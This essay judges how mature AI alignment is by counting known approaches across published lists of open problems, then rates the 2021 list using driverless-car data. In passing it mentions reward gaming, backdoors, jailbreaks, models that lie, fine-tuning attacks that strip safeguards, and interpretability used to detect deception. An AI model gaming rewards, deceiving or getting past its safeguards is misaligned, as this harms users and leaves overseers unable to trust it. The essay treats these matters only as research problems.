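# Judging the Maturity of AI Alignment from Its Published Lists of Open Problems

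## The three problem lists and the question of maturity

AI safety is the field of research that tries to prevent accidents, misuse and other harms from artificial intelligence (AI). AI alignment is the part of the field concerned with the aims of AI systems. Alignment is a problem because developers do not write a modern AI model's behaviour line by line, as they would with ordinary software. They design a training process, the model learns its behaviour from data and feedback, and the developers almost never understand the inner workings that result. Alignment researchers therefore look for ways to give a model the right aims and to check afterwards that it has them.

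Much of this work now concerns large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, call a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as some person intends, and they take that person to be the developer, not the user. They call a system safe when it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm. An aligned system can still be unsafe, because it may try to do what its developer wants and fail for lack of capability. If the developer wants something terrible, alignment makes the system more dangerous. "Assuring", in their title, covers any way of producing evidence that a system is safe or aligned, from tests of its behaviour to a scientific account of how it works.

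In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) set a different target. They want machine learning (ML) models, which learn from data, to represent human values and pursue them safely, including values that are hard to measure, such as wellbeing and good judgement. A method that made models follow their developers' wishes perfectly would achieve most of alignment in the 2024 sense but leave much of the 2021 problem unaddressed.

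Both of these works are problem lists, published documents that set out what their authors regard as the unsolved problems in a field, usually with suggestions for how to start on each. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set the pattern with five problems "ready for experimentation today": avoiding harmful side effects, stopping systems from gaming their reward, overseeing them when checking their work takes a lot of time or money, keeping them safe while they learn by trial and error, and keeping them reliable in unfamiliar surroundings. It illustrates all five with an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to save time, or switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess.

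The state of the problems on a list like this is a much better guide to a field's maturity than their number, since every active field has unsolved problems and an author can always add more. If most of the problems come with a method that partly works, a record of where it fails, and an agreed test for improvement, people in the field mainly need money, staff and time. The field is less mature if most of them have no method that would solve the problem even if everything went well. Researchers there are still working out what an answer would look like, and it is much less clear what extra staff would do.

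The difference matters to anyone who might have to spend a lot on alignment in a hurry. A large crash programme could scale up existing methods with more people, computing power and testing, but it could not count on finding new ones. Hendrycks and colleagues rate two of their problems as ones on which even large research efforts are unlikely to be very fruitful at present. They also warn that safety methods need the test of time, citing a peer-reviewed proof of the four colour theorem whose flaw went unnoticed for years.

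### Who wrote the lists, and for whom

The third list, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), covers a single branch of the field. Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal mechanisms of a neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, produce its behaviour.

| List | Year | Authors | Structure | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
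| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2021 | 4, from one university and two companies | Robustness; monitoring; alignment; systemic safety | 12 problems |
| Anwar and colleagues | 2024 | 42, most of them at universities | Scientific understanding; development and deployment methods; sociotechnical challenges | 18 challenges, 214 research questions |
| Sharkey and colleagues | 2025 | Nearly 30, from companies, non-profits and universities | Methods and foundations; applications; socio-technical problems | No numbering |

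The 2021 list is by Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt at the University of California, Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini at Google and John Schulman at OpenAI. They offered it as a roadmap for machine learning researchers, revised and expanded with five years of hindsight since 2016. Its first area, robustness, is about withstanding hazards and covers two problems, rare extreme events and deliberate attacks. Monitoring is about noticing hazards. Its three problems are detecting anomalies, getting models to report honestly what they know and how sure they are, and finding hidden functions, such as a backdoor that an attacker planted during training.

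Alignment takes up five of the twelve problems. The first is to capture human values in a form that a machine can use, and the second is to get a model to act on them. The third is to stop the model from gaming the proxy that stands in for those values (the paper's example is a boat-racing program that scored highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats). The fourth is to clarify the values themselves, because people's moral views change and some are probably mistaken. The fifth is to avoid consequences that nobody wanted, which even a system that isn't gaming anything can have. Systemic safety, the last area, applies machine learning to the surroundings in which people run AI, through better cybersecurity and better forecasts for decision-makers.

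In a 2022 follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, part of a series on "pragmatic AI safety", Hendrycks and a co-author explained that the paper had limited its discussion of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, because the topic would have put off many academics. The follow-up covers many of the same problems and gives existential risk as the reason for working on them.

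Anwar and colleagues published their list in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2024. It runs to about a hundred pages before the references. They intend it mainly for technical researchers in machine learning and language processing, especially junior researchers and newcomers, and assume no more knowledge than a first-year graduate student would have. Each research question is meant to be about the size of a thesis. They wrote the list partly to counter a growing feeling that worthwhile research on LLMs has become too expensive for universities. In effect, the list is their evidence that alignment and safety are ripe for academic work.

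Seven of its 18 challenges concern the scientific understanding of what LLMs can do and why: how models learn from examples in a prompt, how well they reason, how abilities change with scale, and what new risks arise when models act as agents or when many agents interact. Six more concern development and deployment methods. They cover the shortcomings of techniques that developers already use, including fine-tuning after the main training, testing, tools for interpreting a model's internals, and defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The remaining five are sociotechnical: whose values a model should have, how to limit misuse, how to make systems trustworthy, what to do about economic disruption, and how to govern LLMs.

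Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, assembled the 2025 list for Schmidt Sciences, which funded the work. The contributors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and many other institutions. According to a note at the front, the views in the list are not necessarily those of any individual author, so it is better evidence of what specialists discuss than of what they agree on. It focuses mainly on which directions the field would gain most from prioritising, so its natural readers are people already in the field and those who fund them.

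Its part on methods and foundations mostly follows the steps of reverse engineering. A researcher splits a network into components, proposes what each component does, and then tests the proposal. The authors also treat the opposite approach, in which the researcher starts from a human concept and searches the network for whatever represents it. The part on applications asks what all this could be good for. The authors' summary names eight areas:

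- monitoring and auditing
- control
- predicting behaviour
- improving training and inference
- "microscope AI", which means learning new science from what a network has discovered
- extending the methods to more kinds of model
- human-computer interaction
- policy and governance

The last part, on socio-technical problems, deals with turning technical progress into policy and with awkward philosophical questions about what the field is for.

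### What the authors let in

Each group of authors selected its problems by different criteria. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted problems "ready for research", meaning that people could start or continue work on them within the next few years. They concentrated on cases where more capable models would be less safe, or where the problem looked likely to get harder during the decade. They also kept to empirical machine learning because they expected most of their readers to be technical. They say that the list is not exhaustive.

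The 2021 list has no entry for interpretability as a whole. Hendrycks told the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, that the authors had preferred specific problems about transparency, such as making models honest and detecting abilities that emerge unexpectedly, because these were more tractable and more neglected than interpretability in general. Four years later, a whole list was devoted to interpretability. The authors chose problems for the 2021 list partly for their tractability, so it is less impressive that most of them look tractable.

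Anwar and colleagues call a challenge foundational if assuring the safety and alignment of LLMs would be very difficult without overcoming it. Among foundational challenges, they give priority to those that are unambiguous and not speculative, ready for research, and highly relevant to the harms of current and forthcoming models. They therefore leave out agent foundations, which is theoretical work on what it is to be an agent, and AI systems whose safety could be proved mathematically. They refer readers to other authors for the speculative challenges. They count 13 of the 18 challenges as fully technical and discuss the sociotechnical ones mainly where research might help.

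Sharkey and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as the study of how a model solves a whole class of problems. Earlier interpretability researchers often asked why a model had made one particular decision, or built simple models that people could read directly. The paper includes a wide range of goals, and several have little to do with safety, such as faster inference and extracting new chess ideas from a chess program for grandmasters to learn. The field could make great progress on those goals and be no nearer to knowing whether a model is deceiving its users.

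The 2021 and 2024 lists, at least, favour problems that someone could begin work on. Any count therefore probably overrepresents problems with known approaches, though it is hard to judge by how much from the lists alone.

### Grades, verdicts and the missing count

Of the three lists, the one by Hendrycks and colleagues comes closest to giving a count of the problems that have an approach. In an appendix, they grade each of their twelve problems from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. The tractability grades seem at first to provide that count.

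| Tractability | What the grade means | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| High | A large research effort would be very fruitful, and easy gains remain | Anomaly detection; translating values into action; ML for cybersecurity |
| Middle | The authors expect reliable, continual progress | Rare extreme events; adversarial robustness; representative outputs; hidden functionality; value learning; proxy gaming; informed decision-making |
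| Low | Large efforts are unlikely to be very fruitful for now | Value clarification; unintended consequences |

Tractability is a forecast of what more effort would achieve, so the grades do not divide the list into ten problems with an approach and two without. Anomaly detection has the top grade, yet the authors report that detectors for large-scale images still could not reliably flag random noise of a kind they had not encountered before. A problem can get a high grade because so little of the obvious work has been done. Adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks, has a middle grade. It was among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, but defences were still struggling to keep up with attacks.

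The low grade doesn't reliably mean "no known approach" either. It covers problems that lack the right concepts, but also problems where productive work probably has to wait for much more advanced machine learning. Someone might already have a good plan for a problem of the second kind. For unintended consequences, the authors cite existing work on agents that prefer reversible actions to irreversible ones, and on agents that avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear. Methods therefore existed, even though the authors did not expect much from a big push on the problem as a whole.

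The 2022 follow-up is more useful for judging maturity because it briefly describes what researchers were doing in each area at the time. The list of activities for moral decision-making is fairly long. For honesty, researchers were demonstrating that models can lie and looking for signs of truth and falsehood inside them. The entry for value clarification, by then called automated moral philosophy research, is the single word "Nothing." This is the bluntest statement of inactivity in any of these works. But the entry only records whether people were working on the problem, and people can neglect a problem even when ideas for it exist. Hendrycks and his co-author refer back to the 2021 list for intermediate steps, including building a system that does well in the philosophy olympiad.

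The grades also changed quickly. Value clarification went from two dots for importance in 2021 to three in 2022, perhaps because the later authors argued openly from existential risk. Hendrycks and colleagues called their table a snapshot and a rough sketch, and all the grades predate most of the current work on LLMs.

The 2024 list has no grades. Anwar and colleagues summarise each challenge in a paragraph and give it a title that names a deficiency, such as something that "is lacking" or is "poorly understood", or methods that "struggle" to assure safety. How gloomy a title sounds is a poor guide to how much is known about the challenge. One challenge is titled "In-Context Learning (ICL) Is Black-Box". In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a new task from the examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to the model itself. The title suggests total ignorance, but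 the text describes two developed theories. One is that the model learns a stock of pattern-matching tricks during training and retrieves whichever fits the prompt. The other is that training produces a network that runs a learning procedure of its own while it reads. Researchers have proved that a transformer, the standard LLM design, with 2*L* layers can simulate *L* steps of gradient descent (the usual method of training) on a small two-layer network, but it is unclear whether real LLMs do anything similar. The challenge is unsolved, but researchers do have approaches to it.

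Anwar and colleagues do judge the field as a whole. Most technical work on safety and alignment concerns how developers build models, and they consider this work "not mature enough to offer reliable recipes" for safe and aligned LLMs, though already good enough to inform standards and rules. This is a useful and fair summary of their hundred pages, but it doesn't show which of the 18 challenges are close to a recipe and which are far from one.

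Sharkey and colleagues also give verdicts, but these are scattered and uneven. They think it is probably already feasible to examine a model's internals for signs of unsafe reasoning, even with crude tools. They consider it well beyond the field's present abilities to formally verify large AI systems, meaning to prove mathematically that a system will have some desired property on every input of a given kind. For many other problems, they describe a method and its defects without giving a verdict. They list eight limitations of sparse dictionary learning, for example, the most popular technique for splitting a network's activity into simpler parts. They also concede an "absence of paradigmatic clarity" about which goals the field should pursue, how to grade success, and even how to define interpretability. Such disagreement among specialists would make it hard to mark problems as solved.

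Anyone who counts the problems must also decide what to count, because the lists do not settle it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their four areas as unsolved problems, but they name twelve problems in the appendix and split two of those in the text, which makes fourteen. The 2024 list could be counted by challenge or by question, and the choice makes a large difference because governance is one of the 18 challenges but accounts for 34 of the 214 questions. Some of those 34, such as who owns the data that an LLM creates, could not be answered by a technical method. The 2025 problems are not numbered and have no clear boundaries between them.

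Simply adding up the three lists doesn't work either. The 2024 list counts interpretability as one challenge with eleven subheadings, and several of these reappear in the 2025 list as separate problems, including the difficulty of tracing a network's circuits at scale. A usable count needs a fixed unit for each list, evidence of what researchers have achieved since it was published, and a scale of status finer than solved or unsolved.

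## Rules for counting problems and known approaches

### What counts as one problem

A rater can count the problems in the 2024 list in at least four ways. A total of three is defensible, because Anwar and colleagues remark in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, that their three categories can themselves serve as "meta-challenges". The rater could also count the 18 challenges within the categories, the numbered sub-challenges below those, or the 214 research questions at the lowest level. These levels fit together unevenly in the category on scientific understanding.

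| Challenge | Sub-challenges | Research questions |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 6 | 7 |
| Estimating capabilities | 5 | 14 |
| Effects of scale | 5 | 18 |
| Reasoning | 5 | 7 |
| Models acting as agents | 5 | 6 |
| Many agents together | 5 | 9 |
| Trade-offs between safety and performance | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 35 | 67 |

Suppose researchers found an approach to everything under effects of scale, and to nothing else in the category. The share of challenges with a known approach would be 1 in 7 (14%), while the share of research questions would be 18 in 67 (27%). If they had done the same for agents instead, the share of challenges would still be 14%, but the share of questions would be only 9%. The shares of questions differ because Anwar and colleagues wrote three times as many questions about scale as about agents, not because success with scale is worth three times as much.

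A rater who works upwards from questions to challenges must also decide how many of a challenge's questions need an approach before the challenge counts. Suppose each of the six questions about agents has an even chance of having an approach, independently of the others. The challenge will count 98% of the time if one approach is enough, but less than 2% of the time if all six questions need one. Real questions aren't independent, so the real gap would be smaller. Still, a share of challenges and a share of questions are different quantities, and comparing them makes no sense even on a single list.

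Research questions are also an awkward unit because many of them already contain a method, so they automatically have a proposed approach. One question in the 2024 list is whether people can design "watchdog" agents that detect collusion among other agents. Another is how to adapt contracts and reputation systems from earlier research on multi-agent learning. Other questions are about definitions, such as what the right concept of a "capability" is, and it's hard to say what a method for answering them would look like.

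The choice of unit matters less when the groups are about the same size. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists 16 problems with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, in five categories of three or four problems each. An approach to one whole category would cover 20% of the categories and either 19% or 25% of the problems.

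The challenge is the best unit to count in the 2024 list because Anwar and colleagues wrote each one to stand alone, with a one-paragraph summary that gives a rater a definite statement to judge. The nearest equivalents in the 2021 list are the twelve problems that Hendrycks and colleagues graded. The 2025 list is unnumbered, so a rater has to draw up a set of problems from the text and fix it before rating anything. Otherwise it would be too easy to split the promising problems and combine the hopeless ones. The twelve problems from 2021 and the 18 challenges from 2024 also differ in size, so a small difference between the two lists' shares of problems with known approaches means very little.

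### Four statuses and the evidence for them

Each problem gets one of four statuses. The status applies to the problem as the list states it, so a method for an easier, related problem doesn't count.

| Status | Meaning | Evidence that a rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody has proposed a method that would solve the problem as stated | A recent review that reports the gap, or a search of recent work that finds nothing |
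| Proposed | A method exists in argument, theory or toy settings, but nobody has shown that it helps on current AI models | A description specific enough for someone to try the method and find out that it fails |
| Partial | A method measurably reduces the problem on current models but has known failures | A measurement on a current model, preferably by someone other than the inventors, and a record of the failures |
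| Working | A method meets an agreed test of success under stated conditions | A pass on a test that people other than the inventors accept, with the conditions spelled out |

A problem has a known approach if its status is "proposed" or higher. The evidence for a status should date from 2025 or 2026 if any exists from those years, because a method that helped with the models of 2022 may not help with today's. The status "none" is the hardest to support because it means that no approach exists, and a single new paper can prove that wrong.

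Problems with open-weight models illustrate most of these levels. A model that knows nothing about biological weapons can still answer questions about them if a user gives it a textbook or a scientific paper. Some techniques prevent this, but anyone who has the weights can undo them. Casper and colleagues report that nobody has yet addressed how to make a safeguard that survives such tampering, so this problem is a clear case of "none". Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, is a good example of "proposed". A developer could in principle distribute an encrypted model and still control who uses it, but existing versions of the technique can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and leading models have many billions.

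Filtering dangerous material out of the training data would count as a partial solution. It greatly reduces what a model knows about hazardous biology but does much less to curb simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Researchers tried one version on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and it was ineffective.

The "working" status is rarer. The statistical tests that detect whether two models have a common origin probably come closest. They take few resources to run and suit the narrow problem of comparing one pair of models. But charting the ancestry of everything on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, would require millions of such comparisons, and the tests don't yet handle models merged from several parents. The same research would therefore earn a high status for the narrow problem and a lower one for the wide problem, so a rater has to judge each problem as the list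 words it.

Independent evidence matters because inventors tend to test their own defences too gently. For example, some defences aim to stop people from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples. Their inventors often report that a model resists fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best of them held for only several hundred training steps. One step usually covers several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Still, a rater who relied only on the inventors' papers would overrate some of these defences.

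The "stated conditions" under which an approach works need to include how much time and money an attacker can spend. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that withstands that many steps could therefore pass a test but stop almost no attackers.

#### Whether there is an agreed test

For every problem, the rater should also record, as a yes or no, whether researchers have an agreed test of success. This answer is separate from the problem's status, except that a status of "working" requires a yes. Resistance to tampering gets a no, because researchers measure the effort of an attack in steps, amount of text, computing power or working time, and results on one measure don't translate into another. Two recent toolkits run a range of attacks on a model, but neither covers all the known kinds.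 Developers also rarely run such tests. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model for which anyone reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

A problem can also have a clear test that no method passes. Encrypted models are roughly in this position. Everyone would recognise success if a leading model ran encrypted at a tolerable speed and cost. Such a problem is in better shape than one with the same status and no test, because researchers can at least tell whether they are making progress.

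#### Borderline cases and recast problems

Two kinds of case are hard to place on the scale. In the first, a method measurably reduces a problem, but nobody expects it ever to solve the problem completely. This fits the descriptions of both "none" and "partial", and the rater should give "partial". The rule is generous, but it reserves "none" for problems where researchers have nothing to build on. In the second, a challenge has several parts and a method helps with only one. Here the rater should go by the authors' summary of the whole challenge, and give "partial" for a measured improvement only if that part is central to the summary. Whether it is central is a judgement, and sensible raters will sometimes disagree.

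When researchers drop a problem as stated, or replace it with another, the rater adds the mark "recast" to its status. The evidence should be a statement from people who work on the problem that they have changed their aim. A new name isn't enough. Value clarification, for example, remained much the same problem under its 2022 name. A recast problem keeps the status it earned in its original form, since otherwise researchers could improve their field's score by replacing its hardest problems with easier ones. Recasting may be sensible, because a problem can turn out to rest on a confusion, but the count should show it.

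### The formula and why one cut-off is not enough

The calculation itself is simple:

share at a cut-off = (problems at or above the chosen status) ÷ (all listed problems)

Recast problems still count in the denominator. The cut-off for a known approach can be proposed, partial or working, and the choice can change which of two lists has the higher fraction. Here are two invented lists of 20 problems each.

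| | List X | List Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 |
| Proposed | 12 | 2 |
| Partial | 5 | 8 |
| Working | 1 | 4 |
| Share at proposed or higher | 90% | 70% |
| Share at partial or higher | 30% | 60% |
| Share at working | 5% | 20% |

The field behind List X looks more advanced when a rater counts problems with a known approach (90% against 70% for List Y), but the field behind List Y is twice as far along when the rater counts problems with a method that helps on real models. Both results are correct, because the people working on X have plenty of ideas but have tested few of them, while the people working on Y have made solid progress on most of their problems but have no idea what to do about six. Reporting only the 90% and the 70% would hide this difference, so a rater should give all three shares.

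A report that gives percentages should also give the raw counts. Changing one rating moves the share by more than eight percentage points in a list of twelve problems, and by nearly six in a list of 18. A reader who sees only "58%", and not "seven of the twelve", could mistake the share for a measurement and miss how much it depends on each rating.

### Tractable and fundamental problems in RLHF

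Some authors have already labelled their own problems, and using their labels would save a lot of work. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives every problem it discusses one of two labels. It is an earlier survey with the same first author as the open-weight paper.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train a model on people's judgements of its output. Developers start with a model that can already write text. People judge samples of its output, usually by picking the better of two replies. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to score replies in a way that predicts these judgements. Finally, they train the original model by trial and error to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. They normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting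 model, because without one the model often learns to write nonsense that scores well. In practice, developers repeat these steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still describes methods that learn from feedback or demonstrations as the publicly known state of the art for fine-tuning leading models, though the feedback now comes from AI systems as well as people.

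Casper and colleagues call a problem with RLHF tractable if better methodology could reasonably address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Counting their labels gives 13 tractable problems (57%) and 10 fundamental ones (43%).

| Step of RLHF | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting human feedback | 6 | 4 |
| Training the reward model | 1 | 4 |
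| Training the model itself | 4 | 2 |
| Training both together | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 10 |

It is tempting to read this as "57% have a known approach and 43% have none", but that would be wrong at both ends.

"Fundamental" means that a problem can't be solved within RLHF, though other methods might solve it. One fundamental problem is that people judge difficult work badly. In an experiment that the survey cites, people who checked a model's summaries of passages missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. More feedback from the same people won't fix that, so the problem is fundamental for RLHF. Outside RLHF, researchers are trying ideas such as having people and AI systems evaluate hard tasks together, so the problem has at least a proposed approach.

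Training a model on comparisons between replies has another kind of limit. Suppose that evaluators always value a type A reply at 1. They value a type B reply at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its merits in the other 60% and value it at 0. Even by their own imperfect judgement, type B is worth 4 on average. But when they compare an A with a B, they pick A 60% of the time, so a model that learns from these comparisons will learn to prefer A. The developers could ask for scores out of ten instead. Scores contain more information, but they take more effort to give and vary more from person to person. Casper and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable in practice. Developers can live with it, though, and it would be odd to put it in the same class as a problem that nobody knows how to begin solving.

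One of the ten fundamental problems is that no single reward function can represent a whole society of people who disagree. This problem isn't particular to RLHF, and an appendix to the paper describes it as a limitation of AI alignment in general.

The "tractable" label is no more reliable as a sign that a method exists. Attackers can exploit trained models, for instance with jailbreak prompts, and even game-playing programs that beat every human have lost badly to opponents built to find their weak spots. Casper and colleagues labelled this problem tractable because developers can train models to withstand attacks, but called it a marginal case because attempts to certify that a model would resist realistic attacks had failed in practice. Three years later the problem is still open, and Ziosi and colleagues describe even cutting-edge systems as persistently vulnerable.

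The appendix briefly explains each label, but some of its explanations for the tractable label don't name a method. It says that researchers can address the difficulty of training models efficiently by trial and error "with advancements in RL methodology". For the biases that a model brings from its earlier training, it suggests improved base models. For the difficulty and expense of evaluating a reward model, it suggests thorough and expensive evaluations, which is more a restatement of the problem than an answer to it. These explanations may be reasonable grounds for optimism, but they don't earn the status of proposed because none of them gives researchers anything definite to try.

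The survey acknowledges that the line between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp. It describes five of its 23 problems as marginal, two of them labeled tractable and three fundamental. The tractable share would fall to 48% if all five were labeled fundamental and rise to 70% if all five were labeled tractable, so the survey can't settle whether most of the problems are tractable.

### Why a problem is open

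Ziosi and colleagues classify open problems in risk management for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) by why they remain open. They go through the stages that safety engineers follow in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and put each problem under one of three headings: a lack of scientific or technical consensus, a conflict with established risk management frameworks, or a failure to apply what people already agree on. They sort the problems this way because each kind calls for a different response. Their 39 labels are divided as follows.

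| Stage of risk management | Lack of consensus | Conflict with established frameworks | Failure to apply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Identifying risks | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Analysing risks | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Evaluating risks | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reducing risks | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 8 (21%) | 19 (49%) | 12 (31%) | 39 |

Nearly half of the problems are conflicts with established frameworks. An example from *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* is how to anticipate the consequences of a system early in its life, even though many harms appear only after other companies have built it into their products. For decades, engineers have used standard methods to foresee the consequences of machines with a fixed purpose, but these methods fit badly with a general-purpose model that keeps changing. The lack of consensus is concentrated in risk analysis,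 where researchers disagree about how to test models and what the tests show about the real world.

Some of the 12 failures to apply probably have a known approach, as the label implies, but others don't seem to. One that probably does is that reporting schemes for serious AI incidents rarely lead to corrective action, since other industries have a good deal of relevant experience. Another of the 12 is how to design a classification of AI systems that companies can't game and that works across countries with different laws, and nobody seems close to such a design. A third is how to set objectives for a system that would minimise harm to society in many different settings. There seems to be no agreed answer for developers to apply here, because researchers still disagree about whose values the objectives should reflect, and some argue that technical attempts to balance competing values don't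 address the deeper problem of who holds power.

Conversely, the problem of making machine unlearning last, or permanently removing dangerous knowledge from a model, is listed under "lack of consensus". But it fits the "partial" status almost perfectly, because existing techniques suppress the knowledge in most situations and determined users can bring it back. So the three headings don't match the four statuses, and a rater can't convert one into the other.

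The classification is still worth keeping next to the status, because two problems with the same status can need different things. Regulation or money might help when a method is partial because developers haven't made the effort to use it properly, but when researchers can't agree on how to measure it, they need better science first. Ziosi and colleagues warn against taking a short list of problems as a sign that an area is in good shape. They add that some of the problems they list are permanent conditions that people will have to keep managing. For those problems, "working" can only mean that a method keeps the problem within agreed limits.

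### Checking one rater against another

Two people who apply these rules to the same list will disagree about some of the problems. To measure how much they disagree, both should rate every problem independently, from the same sources, and record their ratings before discussing them. The percentage of problems on which they agree overstates how consistently they apply the rules, because two people who rated at random would also agree on some problems. For example, Casper and colleagues (2023), writing about RLHF, cite three studies in which the people who judged a model's output agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Two people who each chose between two replies by tossing a coin would agree 50% of the time.

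Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed proportion of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. With a chance level of 50%, agreement of 63% gives a kappa of only 0.26, and 77% gives 0.54.

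Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, have rated 20 problems. The numbers are invented. Each row is one of Ana's statuses and each column is one of Ben's, so the 2 in the second row means Ana rated two problems "proposed" for which Ben found no method.

| | Ben: none | Ben: proposed | Ben: partial | Ben: working | Ana's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: none | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Ana: proposed | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
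| Ana: partial | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Ana: working | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben's total | 5 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 20 |

Ana and Ben agree on the problems along the diagonal, which come to 3 + 4 + 6 + 1 = 14 of 20, so *p*ₒ is 0.70. To get the chance level, we multiply Ana's total for each status by Ben's total for the same status, add the results and divide by 20 × 20, which gives (4 × 5 + 7 × 5 + 7 × 8 + 2 × 2) ÷ 400 = 115 ÷ 400 = 0.2875. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.2875) ÷ (1 − 0.2875), or about 0.58, which puts their agreement a bit more than halfway from chance to perfect.

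Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally, which is too harsh for an ordered scale. All six disagreements here are between neighbouring statuses. Weighted kappa counts a one-step disagreement as a third of a three-step one, and it comes to 0.71 on the same ratings.

Since the shares depend on cut-offs, kappa is also worth calculating at each one, with every problem classed as either above or below it.

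| Cut-off | Ana's share | Ben's share | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed or higher | 80% | 75% | 85% | 0.57 |
| Partial or higher | 45% | 50% | 95% | 0.90 |
| Working | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0.44 |

In the last row, Ana and Ben each rate two problems (10%) as having a working method, but they have only one of those problems in common. The matching percentages don't show this disagreement. Neither does raw agreement, which is 90%, mostly because both raters agree that nearly all the other problems lack a working method. Kappa does reflect it, but when a category is this rare, changing the rating of a single problem can change kappa a lot.

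With only 20 problems, kappa is imprecise. A rough 95% interval for the overall figure of 0.58 runs from about 0.3 to about 0.9, and it would be wider for a list of 12. A difference of 0.05 in kappa is therefore too small to show that one set of ratings is more reliable than another. The raters' disagreements are usually more useful than kappa. If most of them are about whether a vague suggestion counts as "proposed", for instance, the raters should tighten that definition and rate the list again.

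Raters can have a high kappa and still be wrong, because two raters who trust the same paper that overstates its results will assign the same wrong status. A lone rater can't calculate kappa, and the best substitute is to cite the evidence for each status so that a reader who disagrees can check the source and redo the count.

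## Rating the 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety

The ratings below cover the twelve problems that Hendrycks and colleagues graded. Calibration and honesty, the two halves of "representative outputs", need separate treatment because researchers measure them quite differently.

### Rare and extreme events

The paper uses driverless cars as its main example of systems that must cope with rare events. In 2021, petabytes of driving data had not made these cars reliable in unusual scenes. Even stop signs caused trouble, because a sign may be tilted, half hidden or made of lights, and a car should ignore one on a shirt or one held upside down by a traffic officer.

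Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, now has a long enough record to judge. According to its published safety data, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. It is 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% for front-to-rear crashes, perhaps because a robotaxi can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

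The human rate includes an upward correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the correction.

In November 2026, according to Sataua's *Fortune* article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco, and another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from freeways on 11 November as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets for the second time that year. The company said there were no injuries or collisions.

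The department's spokesman mentioned similar earlier incidents on 18 May, after which Waymo had made corrections, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Five years after the 2021 list, driverless cars could still respond incorrectly to a person directing traffic by hand.

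The good record and the ban are compatible. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 82% doesn't cover the setting where the cars failed. An injury rate is also an average dominated by the common kinds of crash. If a kind of disaster hasn't happened in *N* miles, we can be 95% confident only that it happens less than about 3 ÷ *N* times per mile. For 271 million miles, that means less than about once in 90 million miles. A disaster that happens once in a billion miles would have a 76% chance of not having happened yet. Road works are much more common than that, so the November failures are more troubling than a failure in a tornado would have been.

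Waymo (2026) describes a simulator, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that lets it practise for scenes almost no one could record, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. The simulator generates realistic camera and sensor data, and Hendrycks and colleagues had recommended simulated data of this kind. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the crash reduction comes from this simulated data.

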